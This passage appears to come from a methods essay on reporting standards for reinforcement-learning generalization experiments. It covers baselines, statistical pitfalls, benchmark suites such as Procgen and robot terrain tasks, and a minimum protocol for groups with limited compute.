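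Asking for numbers instead of yes-or-no answers should make reports more complete, though it doesn't guarantee that researchers will interpret them well. An author can tick "baselines included" without much thought, but readers can easily notice an empty cell for the random floor, and anyone with the code can check a number entered there.

Incentives may matter more than the form. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that rigorous evaluation usually leads to more modest claims, which gives authors a reason to avoid it. NeurIPS (2026) now lets authors choose "Negative Results" as a paper's contribution type. That could make it easier to publish a finding such as "this curriculum does not beat domain randomization", but only if reviewers judge such papers by the quality of the experiment.

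#### Statistics as cover

Agarwal and colleagues warn that statistical sophistication can bring new kinds of abuse. It can also mislead honest people. On Heist, the generalization gaps of Keshari's two networks differed with a p-value of about 0.0006, but both networks had held-out returns close to random play, and over a third of the difference came from returns on the training levels. A paper could have used a correct test and that p-value to present the smaller gap as better generalization. Keshari calls the smaller gap a real measurement but weak evidence about generalization.

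The standard puts low references before intervals because they protect against this error better than any test does. Reporting individual scores also helps. Patterson and colleagues found that some deep Q-learning agents in Cliff World, a simple navigation task, learned to jump off the cliff immediately in every episode. A plot with one point per run would show such failures.

The opposite mistake is to use simple tests without accounting for how many are run. Gilewicz and colleagues compared the best of 14 methods with the other 13 on each of 20 combinations of robot and test set, which makes 260 comparisons at the 5% level. Without correction, at least 13 or so would be expected to come out significant even if all the methods were equally good. They state that they made no correction, so readers can allow for it, for example by trusting patterns that recur across robots more than any single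 result.

#### Suites that don't fit

Some of the ten items make little sense outside Procgen. In the study of walking robots, most methods get new terrain throughout training, so there is no fixed training set to compare with the test set, and the gap in item 2 does not exist. A robot that moves its joints at random would presumably fall over almost at once, so a random floor would be close to zero and uninformative. Masking all observations would remove the robot's sense of its own joints and balance, which it needs even on flat ground.

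Gilewicz and colleagues made sensible substitutions. Their easy version of domain randomization can serve as a low reference. They also test every robot on flat ground, to check that gaining terrain skills has not made it worse at ordinary walking. They take their main results from terrain at a quarter of full difficulty, because on three of the five robots no method solves more than 5% of the hardest levels. A rule requiring the full distribution would have produced a table of near-zero scores.

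Fixed rules can also preserve a bad choice. The standard version of Mountain Car, in which a weak car must rock its way out of a valley, once had no short time limit. Many papers adopted a later version that cut episodes off at 200 steps. Patterson and colleagues tested one algorithm with limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps. Its scores looked better and varied less with the shorter limits, because these cut off the worst episodes.

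For these reasons, the errors the standard is meant to prevent matter more than the exact measurements it lists. Researchers should be free to replace or skip an item if they explain how they have ruled out the corresponding error. For example, they could justify leaving out a floor by explaining that the random policy falls within a second, but not by pointing out that previous papers don't report one.

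### A minimum version

A group with one graphics card and less than a week could choose four Procgen games before training, then run PPO and a new method five times each on every game in easy mode. At three GPU-hours per run, that takes 2 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 120 GPU-hours. One observation-free run per game adds 12, for a total of five and a half days.

The group can still fully meet most of the standard. It can test every final checkpoint on 1,000 new levels with both action rules, measure a random policy's score on the same levels, and publish all 40 scores. With five runs per method, a plot of the individual scores for each game is more informative than an interval. The group can report an interval for the average over the four games.

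Tuning is the hardest requirement to meet with limited compute. A group that can't tune both methods equally can use published settings for PPO and handicap its own method, for example by giving it a smaller network. Patterson and colleagues suggest this because a method that wins despite a handicap would probably win by more in a fair comparison. If the handicapped method loses, the result is inconclusive.

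Sharing random seeds across methods, like sharing test levels, allows paired comparisons, which remove some of the chance variation. Patterson and colleagues recommend separate seeds for the agent and the game, so that two methods can be run on the same levels in the same order even if their networks start differently.

If the standard deviation between runs is 0.10 on Procgen's normalized scale, this design without pairing has about an 80% chance of detecting a true average difference of 0.09. The group could instead spread the same 40 runs over ten games, with two runs per method on each. The average would be about as precise and would cover more of the suite, but two runs are nearly useless for judging a single game.

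A group with even less computing time should first replace the observation-free runs with Procgen's published R_min, then cut games before cutting runs. If only two or three games remain, the paper's title and abstract should name them, because results on Miner and FruitBot, for example, don't establish a result for Procgen as a whole.
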